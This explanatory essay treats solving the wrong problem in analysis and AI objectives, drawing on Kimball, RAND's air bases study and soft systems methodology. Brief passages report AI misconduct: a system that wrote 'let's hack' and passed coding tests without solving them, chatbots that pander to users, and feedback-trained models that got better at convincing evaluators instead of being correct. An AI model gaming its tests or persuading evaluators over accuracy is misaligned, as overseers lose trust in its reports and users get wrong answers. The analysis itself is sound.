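# Solving the wrong problem: how AI objectives come to be mis-posed, and which practices prevent it

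## What counts as solving the wrong problem

A Type III error, or error of the third kind, is giving the right answer to the wrong problem. The name extends the two standard types of error in statistical testing. A Type I error is a false alarm, where a test detects an effect that does not exist. A Type II error is a miss, where a test fails to detect a real effect. A statistician can avoid both and still not help a client who needed the answer to a different question.

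Operations researchers, who use mathematical models to help organisations plan things like routes, stocks and schedules, have studied the error of solving the wrong problem since the 1950s. It is now a practical concern in artificial intelligence too. Developers train an AI system to do well by an objective they have written down, and a capable system can do very well by it without giving anyone what they wanted.

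### Kimball's consulting cases

A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, set down the definition in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957). He admitted that it sounded "almost ludicrous", then showed from consulting practice how easily the error happens.

An engineer studying corrosion wanted to know how the sizes of some particles were distributed. He was willing to assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, but his method could not detect particles below a certain diameter. He took nineteen figures, ranging from 25.6 down to 0.7, to a statistician in another group and asked how to estimate the mean and variance when the smallest values are missing. That question has a standard answer. The statistician was busy and uninterested in the problem, so he gave the engineer a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which are bell curves with one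 end cut off, and both men were satisfied.

Back at his desk, the engineer computed a statistic that fell far outside the range of a table he needed from the reprint. He checked his arithmetic, found no mistake and went back to the statistician. In the longer conversation that followed, the statistician learned where the numbers came from. The engineer had suspended the particles in a liquid and measured how the concentration fell as they settled. A physical law then gives the percentage of particles larger than a certain diameter, and the time since settling began determines that diameter. The nineteen figures were therefore the diameters at which the engineer had taken readings, not the sizes of nineteen particles, and the data to analyse were the percentages that went with them. The right tool was probit analysis, which fits a curve to percentages observed at fixed levels. The missing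 small sizes, which were all the engineer had asked about, only made the estimates somewhat less precise.

Nothing in the reprint was wrong, and the same is true of the statistical work in Kimball's other cases. A geneticist comparing neutrons with gamma rays knew that gamma rays made up about 7 per cent of his neutron dose, so he cut the recorded dose by 7 per cent. But his mutation count still included the mutations that the gamma rays caused, and the statistician who compared the two sets of results never asked what the "correction" was. Another researcher telephoned a friend to ask how to compare two correlation coefficients, and got a method that was sound for independent coefficients, but his were not independent because they shared a variable. Kimball blamed poor communication on both sides, but he thought the consultant, who is paid to ask questions, had the greater duty.

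Other statisticians have used "type III error" for different mistakes. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, keeps Kimball's sense and notes that some medical statisticians use the term for concluding from a trial that the worse of two treatments is better. Adams and Hester (2013), in *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, quote an older definition from 1948, in which the error is to find a real difference between groups but name the wrong group as the highest. Kimball's sense is the one that matters for choosing objectives.

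### A probability without a reference list

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, quantified the error as the probability that someone has solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. To calculate it, they start with a set of basic representations of the problem and track how the value of a given state of affairs changes from one to the next.

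The difficulty is where that set comes from. A laboratory can measure a medical test's false-alarm rate by running it on people whom doctors know to be healthy, but nobody has a comparable collection of situations whose right problems are known. In *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, Mitroff and Bonoma (1978) put "right" and "wrong" in quotation marks when they restated the definition, and acknowledged that the values in the criterion come from the decision maker's own feelings, attitudes and beliefs about each viewpoint. The resulting number describes one person's belief that a viewpoint is false, given an initial belief in its rival, not how often errors occur. It can expose a disagreement worth having, but it cannot reflect any representation left out of the set.

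Whether a problem is the wrong one depends on what somebody needs to know or do, so often there is no single right problem. Hand describes a trial comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after thirty days on a sensitising drug. If the radiotherapy-only group starts treatment at once, the trial shows which regime works better in a clinic. If that group also waits thirty days, the trial isolates the effect of the drug. Both questions are legitimate, and the answer to one may not help with the other.

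The probability definition still has one use, which is to show how much the chance of a sound formulation limits the chance of a correct result. Adams and Hester treat formulation, analysis and solution as stages in series, so a correct result requires all three to go well. If the chance of a sound formulation is 0.6 and the later stages succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 0.9, the whole process succeeds about 51 per cent of the time, and perfecting the analysis raises that only to 54 per cent. Adams and Hester concede that the formulation figure is hard to estimate, which is presumably one reason people spend their effort on the analysis.

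### The chain from concern to action

Turning a concern into an action takes several steps. Someone with a concern settles on a purpose and states it to an analyst or developer as a brief. Someone then picks a measure, an observable quantity that stands for the purpose, and writes it into an encoded objective, the form that a machine optimises. A solver or an AI system then chooses an action. The formulation is the version of the problem that the solver works on, with its objective, options, constraints and boundary. Any step can go wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

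Take the step from concern to purpose. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, uses the canals of Florida, where residents and business owners worry that the water is rising faster than anyone expected. They disagree about how far the sea is rising, some will not pay for spillways, and they differ on how pure water must be before it counts as drinkable. An analyst can pass over all this and write an equation that links the water level to the number of spillways and the level of the holding pools. The equation looks well structured and leaves the quarrel out. (Soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland developed, is a way of exploring situations where people disagree about the purpose itself.)

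Kimball's engineer broke the next link. His purpose was sound, and his brief misdescribed it.

An analyst turning a brief into a measure can end up solving the wrong problem by counting the wrong people. Hand reports a trial of two drugs for stomach ulcers. Among patients who stayed in the trial, 11 of 18 recovered on the first drug and 13 of 15 on the second, or 61 and 87 per cent. Another 11 in each group had dropped out because of side-effects. If the analyst counts them as failures, the rates fall to 38 and 50 per cent. The second drug still does better, but its lead shrinks from 26 percentage points to 12, and a doctor deciding what to prescribe needs the smaller figure.

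A good measure can still be encoded incorrectly. The modelling errors listed in *OptArgus* (2026) include optimising the wrong quantity, optimising in the wrong direction, leaving out a cost term, and treating a firm requirement as a preference. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a car that may never make its turn at a busy junction if developers encode safe driving as always giving way. The last step, from encoded objective to action, fails when the solver optimises the objective badly.

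*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), a study of applied data science projects, concludes that making a goal workable for data science always changes it subtly. So it is usually more useful to ask how much value a formulation loses than whether it is the right one.

### The forms an AI objective takes

People give objectives to AI systems in four main forms.

- **A reward function** is a rule that scores the system's behaviour during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the system tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. The car that always gives way could be the product of one.
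- **A training label** is the answer that a developer attaches to an example, such as "cat" to a photograph. Training then reduces a loss function, which measures how far the system's outputs are from the labels. As *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) points out, this function only approximates the true objective of labelling images correctly.
- **Human ratings** are judgements that people make of a system's outputs, and training favours outputs like those they rated highly. What pleases a rater may not be what serves them. A chatbot trained for approval can learn to pander to its users' opinions, according to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their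 answers were correct, and no better at getting them correct.
- **A written specification or instruction** states in words what the system should do. It may be a long "constitution" that a developer publishes, or one line that a user types.

One product can depend on several of these at once. A written policy may guide the raters, their ratings may shape the model, and a user's instruction may then give the model a task. A fault in any of them can affect the final answer.

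### Failures that resemble a mis-posed objective

A bad result may come from a solver that fell short rather than from a mis-posed problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) divides a trained model's shortfall into three parts: the model may be too limited to represent the best answer, its training data are only a sample, and the training procedure stops before finding the best fit. All three are measured against the stated learning objective, so a developer could eliminate them without learning anything about whether that objective was the right one to pursue.

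Exploiting a loophole is harder to separate from solving the wrong problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that satisfy the letter of a request and violate its spirit. In one case that the *Singapore Consensus 2026* recounts, an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The two failures overlap because a loophole also requires a gap in the encoded objective, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes such "specification gaming" to a flawed specification. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what a conscientious person would have done with the same brief. In the programming case, that person would have written working code, so the brief was fine and the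 scoring was flawed. But given the engineer's question about truncated samples, a conscientious person would have handed over the same reprint, so the fault was in the question.

A system can also learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always in the same place at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, since the agent earned it if and only if it got the coin. DeepMind attributes the failure to underspecification, because the training levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the end". These explanations are compatible, since a reward rule can be right for every possible level even when the levels used in training don't distinguish the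 two goals. One can diagnose such a case by scoring the bad behaviour against the encoded objective. The agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, whereas a bad outcome scores well under a mis-posed objective, though one system can have both faults.

### Splitting the loss in two

A small piece of algebra separates the harm that a formulation does from the harm that a solver does. Let V be the true value of a plan to the people concerned, and U the stated measure that the solver maximises. V* is the highest true value among all the plans really open to them. Then:

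V* − V(chosen) = [V* − V(best by U)] + [V(best by U) − V(chosen)]

The left side is the total loss. The first bracket is the formulation loss, the value that goes missing because the best answer to the stated problem is not the best answer to the intended one. It can never be negative. The second bracket is the solver term, the difference in true value between the plan that a perfect solver would pick and the plan actually chosen. Consider three plans:

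| Plan | Stated measure U | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

The best plan is C, so V* is 9. A perfect optimiser picks A, which has the highest score, 10, but a true value of 2. It loses 9 − 2 = 7, all of which is formulation loss, so the solver term is zero. A weaker optimiser that stops at B loses only 3, because its formulation loss is also 7 but its solver term is 2 − 6 = −4. Replacing the weaker optimiser with the perfect one would raise the score by 2 and lower the true value by 4.

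A better solver can help or do harm because the sign of the solver term depends on the formulation, so people cannot judge an upgrade by the score alone. If U ranked the plans in the same order as V, the formulation loss would be zero and any improvement in the solver could only help.

The first bracket also covers options that the formulation left out. Suppose a plan D, worth 12, is not in the brief. V* becomes 12 and the formulation loss rises to 10, although the solver still chooses among the same three plans. Attributes missing from U can add to the loss in a similar way.

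A theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) bounds the loss from maximising a stand-in for the true objective, provided that the two share a scale. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the smallest value, across all plans, of a plan's shortfall from the best true value plus the amount by which the stand-in underrates it. The second is the largest amount by which the stand-in overrates any plan. In the example, the first term is −1, the smallest of 7 − 8 = −1 for plan A, 3 − 2 = 1 for plan B and 0 + 4 = 4 for plan C. The second term is 8, also from plan A. The total is 7, exactly what the perfect optimiser loses. A single badly overrated plan can be enough to cause a large loss, because a maximiser picks the plan with the highest score and overrating raises a plan's score.

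In practice nobody has column V; if they did, they would optimise it. The decomposition is most useful in reviews after the fact and in experiments where the researchers build in the true value themselves.

### Why a good score is weak evidence

A solver that returns plan A can also return a correct proof that no plan scores higher. That proof takes the formulation as given, as do the usual checks that the program ran, that the plan respects the listed constraints and that the score went up. Kimball's engineer checked his arithmetic and found it sound. Passing such checks is not a reason for confidence that the formulation is right. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* uses the engineers' terms for this distinction. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society.

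Large language models now translate written descriptions of decision problems into optimisation programs, which can run successfully while solving the wrong problem. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2, since replaced by newer versions, produced programs that a solver could run 91.1 per cent of the time on problems with several interacting parts, but only 0.5 per cent of its formulations were correct. Feeding the solver's error messages back to the model, the standard remedy, can help only with the 21 to 31 per cent of failures that are pure coding errors, because a program that runs cleanly on the wrong problem produces no error message.

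Newer models do far better but still fail in similar ways. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on 31 tasks from paid operations research projects, using the original client materials. When a model's solution met every requirement, its quality averaged between 97 and 101 per cent of the human expert's. But between 12 and 55 per cent of deliveries, depending on the model, broke at least one requirement. Coding and delivery mistakes were the largest category of error for only two of the eleven models. For Grok 4.6, the strongest overall, 69 per cent of the errors concerned the objective or the handling of uncertainty and information. A broken requirement does not always mean a mis-posed problem, and these figures count errors without measuring how much each kind contributed to the failures. Even so, the researchers could catch the errors only because they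 had checks, hidden from the models, against the clients' original requirements.

A check can only partly do without that outside knowledge. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test a program by changing its numbers and observing how the results change. If a larger budget makes the best plan worse, the program must contain an error, and the tester can see this without knowing the correct answer. Their tests flagged none of the faithful programs and caught 56.1 per cent of core formulation errors. Some errors are provably undetectable by any test of this kind, and Li and Hai never treat a pass as proof of correctness. The tests also take the meaning of each number from the written description, so a program that faithfully follows a description of the wrong problem will pass.

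People therefore tend to catch these errors through something outside the analysis, and often by luck. The engineer's error surfaced because one statistic happened to lie beyond the range of a table. The two men who had settled a question by telephone happened to attend the same seminar, where the researcher thanked the other man and mentioned what his variables were. Kimball observed that people hear only about the errors of the third kind that somebody corrected, and he thought there must be many more for each one corrected.

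## Questioning the brief before accepting it

Kimball's statistician could have found out what the engineer's numbers were by asking on the first day. By the time an analyst or developer arrives, someone has already noticed something wrong, settled on an explanation and stated it. The first task is to find out whether that statement describes the right problem to work on.

Much of the advice on questioning a brief comes from systems analysis, which applies operations research and neighbouring disciplines to large policy questions. *Pitfalls of Analysis* (Majone and Quade, 1980) collects mistakes that experienced analysts had made or seen. The first mistake in Edward Quade's chapter on formulation is haste. Analysts trained in quantitative methods tend to feel that they have not done any analysis until they have built a model and started calculating, so they assume they know what the problem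 is and never ask.

### Questions to put to a brief

Before accepting a brief, an analyst can ask what decision depends on the answer, who would act differently because of it, what solution the brief already assumes, and what would happen if nobody did anything.

The decision determines how many options the analysis should cover and in how much detail. A city still choosing between trams and buses needs a quick, rough comparison of many options, but once it has chosen buses, it needs a detailed comparison of similar vehicles. Quade warns against supplying the detailed study to someone who needs the rough one. Sometimes no decision depends on the answer, because the client wants a study as an excuse for delay or as cover for a choice already made.

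Asking who would act differently can reveal reasons to reject a promising proposal. Majone and Quade's shorter guide, *Beware the Pitfalls* (1980), describes researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health who found they could keep discharged patients from returning to hospital by having a social worker from the patient's home county visit before discharge and help plan it. When the researchers proposed this to a state welfare commissioner, he asked who would pay for the travel, whether ordinary county workers could keep to the project's caseload of about six patients, and whether hospital staff would welcome visitors who might cost them their jobs. He also said that few patients were being readmitted, so he doubted that anyone would notice the improvement. The researchers had shown that their method worked but had not asked how many readmissions there were to prevent.

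A brief that names something to buy, build or site usually assumes a solution. An official who asks for the best site for a new health centre may want better health services in the district. Several small clinics or longer hours at existing hospitals might provide them more effectively, but an analyst who only compares sites won't find out. New York's fire department wanted a computerised communications system to relieve its workload. The analysts it worked with switched most of their effort to the workload itself, and found that computerising communications would make a negligible difference.

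A complaint can also mislead by describing a symptom. Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher, told a story about an office building whose tenants complained that the lifts were slow. Engineers proposed faster or additional lifts, but every option was too expensive. Then someone suggested that people were bored while they waited. The manager put mirrors in the lobby, and the complaints stopped. The story is usually told without a named building, a date or any measurements, so it is a teaching story and not evidence, but it shows why an analyst should ask exactly what people mind.

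### Where bad briefs come from

Clients tend to consider only what they control. The agency responsible for the Delaware estuary studied outdoor recreation only on the estuary, although there were probably better places for it nearby. Its sanitary engineers then judged the water by its dissolved oxygen, as was usual in their profession, which drew attention to the industrial stretch between Philadelphia and Wilmington. The economists accepted the engineers' definition of the problem without question. The agency ended up choosing among ways to raise the oxygen level there, none of which would have made the river more suitable for recreation. Majone and Quade conclude that accepting a technical expert's first formulation uncritically is as serious a mistake as accepting the client's.

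Constraints need the same scrutiny. In one weapons study, somebody set an arbitrary limit on acceptable casualties, and the resulting plans spent 100 million dollars at the margin to save one life. The same money could probably have saved many more lives elsewhere. An analyst can often expose such a cost by relaxing the limit slightly and solving the problem again.

Yadav and Korukonda, in *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification* (1985), say the error has diverse sources that are often hard to identify. *The Fact-Net Model*, a paper on a procedure for diagnosing problems, attributes the error to a lack of formal training in identifying them. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* puts more weight on specialisation. An industrial engineer, for example, sees an inefficient flow of materials where other consultants would see a problem from their own fields. The two explanations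 call for different remedies, because more training within one speciality might even strengthen the bias, and a second specialist from another field would be a better check.

People can also become attached to a tool. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, mocked colleagues who learned a new mathematical technique and then looked earnestly for a problem it might fit. A study he had led earlier is the best-known example of an analyst changing the question.

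### The strategic air bases study

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND, whose work it sponsored, to find the best locations for overseas bomber bases. Congress had authorised 3.5 billion dollars for building air bases that fiscal year, including 1.5 billion for overseas bases for Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force. The request was about factors such as terrain and climate. Watts (2017) reports in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* that it looked so tedious that Wohlstetter, then a consultant, nearly declined it.

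The brief assumed that the bombers would fight from overseas bases. Wohlstetter realised that those bases would become easier to destroy as Soviet forces grew, and Air Force base planning had not yet allowed for a Soviet Union with many nuclear weapons. He therefore asked where and how to base the whole force, and how to operate it from the chosen bases. RAND's managers were reluctant to staff another large study, so he persuaded an aeronautical engineer and two economists to join him.

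Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four ways of operating the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961:

- move them in wartime to advanced bases overseas, much as the Air Force had planned for its medium bombers
- move them in wartime to overseas bases further from the enemy
- fly them from the United States and refuel them in the air
- fly them from the United States and land them overseas only to refuel

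The team separated the costs of a particular site, such as weather and construction, from the costs of its position relative to targets, enemy defences, supplies and the enemy's own bases. The Air Force had asked about sites, which did differ, and construction in the Arctic could cost at least five times as much as elsewhere. But position mattered more, because it affected how many bombers an enemy could destroy on the ground.

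The team expected an attack to seriously damage most of the force before it took off under a plan like the original one. Refuelling in the air made the bombers less vulnerable, but using it to extend the combat radius of the B-47, the main medium bomber, from 1,750 to 5,200 nautical miles multiplied the system's cost by ten. The team judged refuelling on the ground overseas best, because the bombers would spend only a small part of their time at the exposed bases. RAND had struggled to choose criteria for earlier bomber studies, and here too the main test became clear only as the work went on. It was whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back.

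The team briefed the Air Force about 92 times, and the Air Force adopted the main recommendation. Quade later credited the study with making the bomber force more secure and saving a billion dollars in planned overseas construction.

Some of that credit is doubtful. Quade was a RAND colleague, and Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force's programme already had many elements of their preferred system and was moving closer to it. The team's briefings may have caused part of that movement, but nobody can now say how much of the billion dollars came from changing the question. The comparison does establish that the original plan had less striking power than any other system examined, so even a perfect answer to the Air Force's question would only have found the best sites for that plan.

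### How often a premature solution precedes failure

Paul Nutt's research gives a better idea of how common the problem is than a single famous case can. Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, spent much of his career collecting real decisions and tracing their outcomes. *Types of Organizational Decision Processes* (1984) profiled 78 decisions in service organisations and found that most of the processes centred on a ready-made solution. *Surprising but True* (1999) examined 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada. About half of the decisions failed, and managers had used failure-prone tactics in roughly two-thirds of the 356. These tactics included imposing a solution, limiting the search for alternatives and using power to push a plan through. Managers did better when they first made clear why anyone needed to act, set objectives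 and searched widely.

This is the largest body of evidence that settling on a solution too early is associated with failure, but it does not prove that one causes the other. Managers may impose solutions when time is short or opposition is strong, and either condition could make a decision fail however it was reached. Nutt also judged success largely by whether an organisation put a decision into use and kept using it. An organisation can keep using a solution to the wrong problem for years, or abandon a good plan when its sponsor leaves. His failure rate therefore does not measure how often organisations solved the wrong problem, known as a Type III error.

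### The same mistake in AI projects

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience building AI or machine learning models in industry or academia. It identifies five root causes of failure. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the most common was that people in the business misunderstood or miscommunicated what problem they needed AI to solve. The report's recommendations would have been familiar to Quade: technical staff should understand a project's purpose, and teams should focus on the problem rather than the technology and choose problems that will still matter after they have worked on them for at least a year.

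The interviewees build models, and their leading explanation for project failure puts much of the blame on those who commission the models, so interviews with executives might have produced a different ranking. The study's 65 interviews were about the causes of failure and could not have established how often AI projects fail. It is often quoted for the claim that more than 80 per cent do, but RAND's own newsletter attributes that figure to "some estimates".

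Direct observation partly supports the interviews. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) reports on researchers who spent four years with software developers at a multinational fashion company. One team built a successful tool for distributing products to shops, but its next tool, meant to improve "retail productivity" (the ratio of sales to payroll costs), failed. Many store managers thought this ratio had little to do with running a shop well and put little effort into helping the developers. Asking early on who would act differently might have revealed this. But the projects differed in other ways too, and two cases cannot show which difference mattered most. The first had about ten specialists with one boss and much the same task, while the second had nearly 200 managers with different bosses and very different shops.

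Even a client who knows exactly what they want needs someone to turn it into a quantity a model can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes three choices in this step: what to predict, what information to predict it from, and which cases to cover. A bank deciding whom to lend to may ask for a prediction of "creditworthiness", which a data science team may then define as the probability of missing a payment. That definition changes the question, because a borrower who pays one instalment late and then repays everything now counts as a bad risk, though the bank may have made a good profit on the loan.

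Samir Passi and Solon Barocas watched a corporate data science team do this kind of translation during six months of fieldwork. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, they describe it as uncertain work that involves many people and much discretion, especially in choosing target variables and proxies. A team can adopt one formulation even when another seems ethically preferable. They argue that whether people consider a project fair often depends as much on the choice of formulation as on the finished model, yet ethical assessments tend to take that choice for granted.

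### Template anchoring in AI agents

An AI agent can also replace the problem in a brief with a more familiar one. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this template anchoring. The agent sees a word such as "delivery" or "warehouse" and applies a standard textbook problem without checking that it fits. The paper's tests use business descriptions that invite this mistake.

One description concerns a workshop that cuts customers' orders from rolls of material. Orders arrive throughout the day, with deadlines of 50 or 70 minutes. Fetching a roll from storage takes 30 minutes, the workshop normally holds only three rolls, and reducing waste is the last of four priorities. A good system would sometimes delay an order in case another for the same material arrives. The description's vocabulary, however, suggests the cutting stock problem, in which a planner knows all the orders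 in advance and wants to waste as little material as possible. Fu and colleagues say that treating the task this way often leads to two or three times as many trips to and from storage.

The paper proposes template anchoring but does not measure it directly. Its list of failure modes comes from earlier research and the structure of its own tasks, not from a count of the errors that agents made. It defines an "anti-template score" but reports no values for it in the results section. Instead, it infers anchoring from the agents' low marks for the correctness of their mathematical models. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of five AI models overall, averaged about 1.65 out of 5 on this measure. The agents were better at turning their own formulations into code than at getting the formulations right. Anchoring would produce that pattern, but so would forgetting a constraint.

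An agent can also get low marks when it has solved the right problem. In one task, the agent must divide twelve engineers between two product lines. An agent that checks the possible divisions and finds the best one can get no more than 2 out of 5 for its model, because the marking scheme requires a particular advanced technique. The AI models tested are also well behind today's, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current agents anchor.

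Unlike the brief in the air bases case, the description in Opti-Agent-Bench is sound, and the agent fails by misreading it. The tests therefore cannot show whether an agent would challenge a bad brief or ask its user about it.

### When to take the brief as given

Clients may reasonably find this questioning slow and presumptuous, since they know their own business and asked for something specific. Quade partly agreed. He thought that ignoring what a client says he wants would be at least as serious an error as accepting it uncritically.

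Majone and Quade describe a US Secretary of the Interior who had to decide whether to award contracts for Currant Creek Dam, the next part of a large water project in Utah. His analysts studied the whole project and argued against completing it, because cheaper and less damaging alternatives could meet the area's most important water needs. But the secretary was under political pressure to continue building and had more important matters to deal with. He wanted to know whether the dam would be useful on its own, so that he could put off deciding on the whole project. It turned out that he could, but his analysts had been too absorbed in the larger question to consider whether the dam would be useful by itself.

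A wider question can also be one that nobody can act on. Analysts studying San Francisco's housing knew that the market extended well beyond the city, but they limited their study to the city because a regional plan would have needed agreement from many authorities their client could not influence.

Questioning the brief takes a lot of time. Several analysts told Quade that a project's leaders should spend up to 40 per cent of their effort working out what the problem is, but sponsors seldom allow that much. Some of this work can come later. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) recommends an iterative process, so an analyst can ask the obvious questions, start work and return to the brief when early results look odd.

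Questioning the brief is worthwhile when the chance that it leads to a better decision, multiplied by the value gained if it does, is greater than the cost of the time and delay. If changing the air bases question did save a billion dollars, even a one-in-twenty chance of that saving would have justified spending up to 50 million dollars on the inquiry. A dispatcher who asks for a delivery route every morning and can change it by lunchtime should get the route without being questioned.

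An analyst can usually accept a brief when the decision is easy to reverse, when the client has asked the same question before and used the answer successfully, or when someone with the authority to settle the larger question has already considered and settled it. Accepting the brief is also safe if every plausible reading of it leads to the same recommendation. A brief deserves more resistance when it commits a lot of money for a long time, names a solution without stating its purpose, or comes from someone who will not have to live with the result.

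An analyst who changes the question should still answer the original one. Wohlstetter's team started from the Air Force's existing plan and compared it with the alternatives on the same terms. The Air Force could see how its own plan performed and remained free to keep it.

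## Exploring a disputed situation with soft systems methodology

Wohlstetter's team could change the Air Force's question because both wanted a bomber force that could survive an attack. In many situations people want different things, and the analyst cannot settle whose purpose the work should serve by asking a better question. Russell Ackoff called such a situation a mess. Reynolds and Holwell (2020), in *Introducing Systems Approaches*, contrast a mess with a difficulty, where people can take the purpose for granted and only have to work out how to achieve it. In a mess, people also have to agree on what the problem is.

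Soft systems methodology (SSM) is one of the most widely used ways to explore a disputed situation. It is one of the problem structuring methods, in which a facilitator uses mostly diagrams to help a group agree on what the problem is before anyone tries to solve it.

### Why the Lancaster group gave up on given objectives

In the mid-1960s Gwilym Jenkins founded Britain's first university systems department, at Lancaster, and had its researchers work on real problems in outside organisations. They started from systems engineering, which involves naming a system, defining its objectives and then designing it to meet them. Jenkins expected the projects to build up knowledge about production systems, distribution systems and so on.

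*Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland, 2000), a retrospective on thirty years of this work, explains why that did not happen. The researchers struggled to answer the procedure's first two questions, what the system was and what its objectives were. Usually, the organisation saw a problem partly because these questions were hard to answer.

In one early case, a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked how to improve the Concorde project. Checkland and a colleague modelled "a system to carry out the project", assuming without question that Concorde was an engineering project. But Britain was trying to join the European Common Market at the time, and President de Gaulle of France, who was vetoing its entry, made the Anglo-French aircraft a test of Britain's sincerity. Checkland later thought that a model of Concorde as a political project might have been at least as useful. The researchers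 had chosen between these views without noticing, but Checkland does not report that the engineering model did any harm, so the effect of their choice is unknown.

The programme's first project was in a failing textile company. Its new marketing director was the first senior manager the company had hired from outside. He had plenty of relevant ideas, but his colleagues were suspicious of him as a newcomer. Their suspicion limited what he could get done, but it would not have appeared in any statement of the company's objectives.

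An organisation's objectives, even when written down, may not be enough for an engineer to work out what to build. Checkland's example is Europe's Common Agricultural Policy, which had three equally important aims: to raise farm productivity, protect farm jobs and give consumers the best possible service. Progress towards one tends to hinder progress towards the others.

Checkland accepts that some problems come with a known objective, such as raising the output of a chemical plant, but he calls them "the occasional special case". His own projects cannot show how rare such problems are. Organisations brought these projects to a university because they were stuck, so disputed purposes were probably more common in the projects than in management generally.

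The group built several models, each expressing one declared point of view, and used them to ask questions about a situation. They stopped looking for the system that the situation "really" was. One model might treat a prison purely as a way of punishing people, and another purely as a way of rehabilitating them. No real prison matches either model, but comparing a prison with both shows what its staff disagree about.

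### Finding out about the situation

*Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) describes the mature method as a cycle of four activities: finding out, modelling, using the models to structure a debate, and deciding on action. People move back and forth between them.

In a hypothetical example of how the steps fit together, a hospital's operations director asks a developer for "AI to reduce missed appointments". The request sounds like a well-defined prediction task, and the developer could start training a model the same day.

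A user of SSM starts by drawing a **rich picture**, an informal sketch of the people, structures, processes and quarrels in the situation. A picture suits this better than prose because it shows many relationships at once. At the hospital, it might show a doctor sitting idle at ten and running late at noon, a scheduler who knows which patients rarely come, a patient who would lose a day's pay by attending, and a queue of people waiting for a first appointment. The user then shows the picture to the people in it and asks what is wrong or missing. When Checkland's colleagues did this for a British health authority and one of its hospitals, the drawing was so tangled that it became known as "the briar patch". Talking people through it still corrected mistakes and brought out what they thought the main issues were.

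Three analyses go with the picture. Analysis One identifies who asked for the work (the client), who is doing it (the practitioner), and who could reasonably count as an owner of the issue. The list of owners should include the client, but never only the client. Checkland and Poulter contrast this with a senior RAND manager's statement that a RAND analyst serves a decision-taker who legitimately holds power, which in their view makes the client the only owner. At the hospital, the owners might include patients who miss appointments, patients who would have to share a slot, doctors, schedulers and the local bus company. An owner need not know the issue exists. In a study of a Liverpool community centre, the researchers listed the city's social services department as a possible owner before anyone in the department had seen a problem.

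Analysis Two covers roles (the positions people hold), norms (the behaviour others expect of them) and values (the standards by which others judge that behaviour). The practitioner keeps a dated file and adds to it after every meeting or chat. At the hospital, the file might record that people praise clinic managers for a full list but not for finding out why a patient stayed away.

Analysis Three covers what gives people power in this setting, and how they get, use and protect it. In one consultancy, two managers began to disagree during a joint interview, and one told the other, "you're NKT; I'm KT", meaning "never knew Tom" and "knew Tom". Tom was the firm's dead founder. The researchers learned that a change had a chance only if Tom's old colleagues supported it. In British hospitals in the early 1970s, changes needed the support of senior doctors. If the same is true of the invented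 hospital, a schedule that makes its doctors finish late will fail however well it scores.

### Two root definitions of one request

The next step is to write **root definitions**, one-sentence statements of a purposeful activity as seen from one point of view. A useful form is "do P by Q in order to achieve R", which says what the activity is, how people do it and why. The writer must be able to defend Q as a plausible way of doing P. The hospital's request supports at least two definitions:

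- **Fill clinic slots.** A system to keep clinic slots in use (P), by matching bookings to the number of patients likely to attend (Q), in order to make full use of staff time (R).
- **Get patients the care they need.** A system to see patients by the date their condition requires (P), by finding and removing what keeps them away (Q), in order to protect their health (R).

The CATWOE checklist then tests whether each definition is complete.

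| Letter | Fill clinic slots | Get patients the care they need |
|---|---|---|
| **C**, customers: the people who benefit or suffer | Managers and doctors; patients who share a slot | Patients with a referral; staff who rearrange bookings |
| **A**, actors: the people who do the work | Schedulers | Schedulers, a patient-contact team, drivers |
| **T**, transformation: what changes, and into what | Unused slots become used slots | Patients needing a consultation become patients who have had it |
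| **W**, worldview: the belief that makes T worth doing | An empty slot wastes scarce staff time | A missed appointment leaves someone untreated |
| **O**, owner: whoever could stop it | Operations director | Medical director |
| **E**, environment: constraints that the definition takes as given | Clinic hours, staff numbers, patients' attendance habits | Clinic hours, staff numbers, patients' jobs and health |

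Many people get the transformation wrong. The output must be the input in a changed state, so "need for food" can become "need for food met" but not "food".

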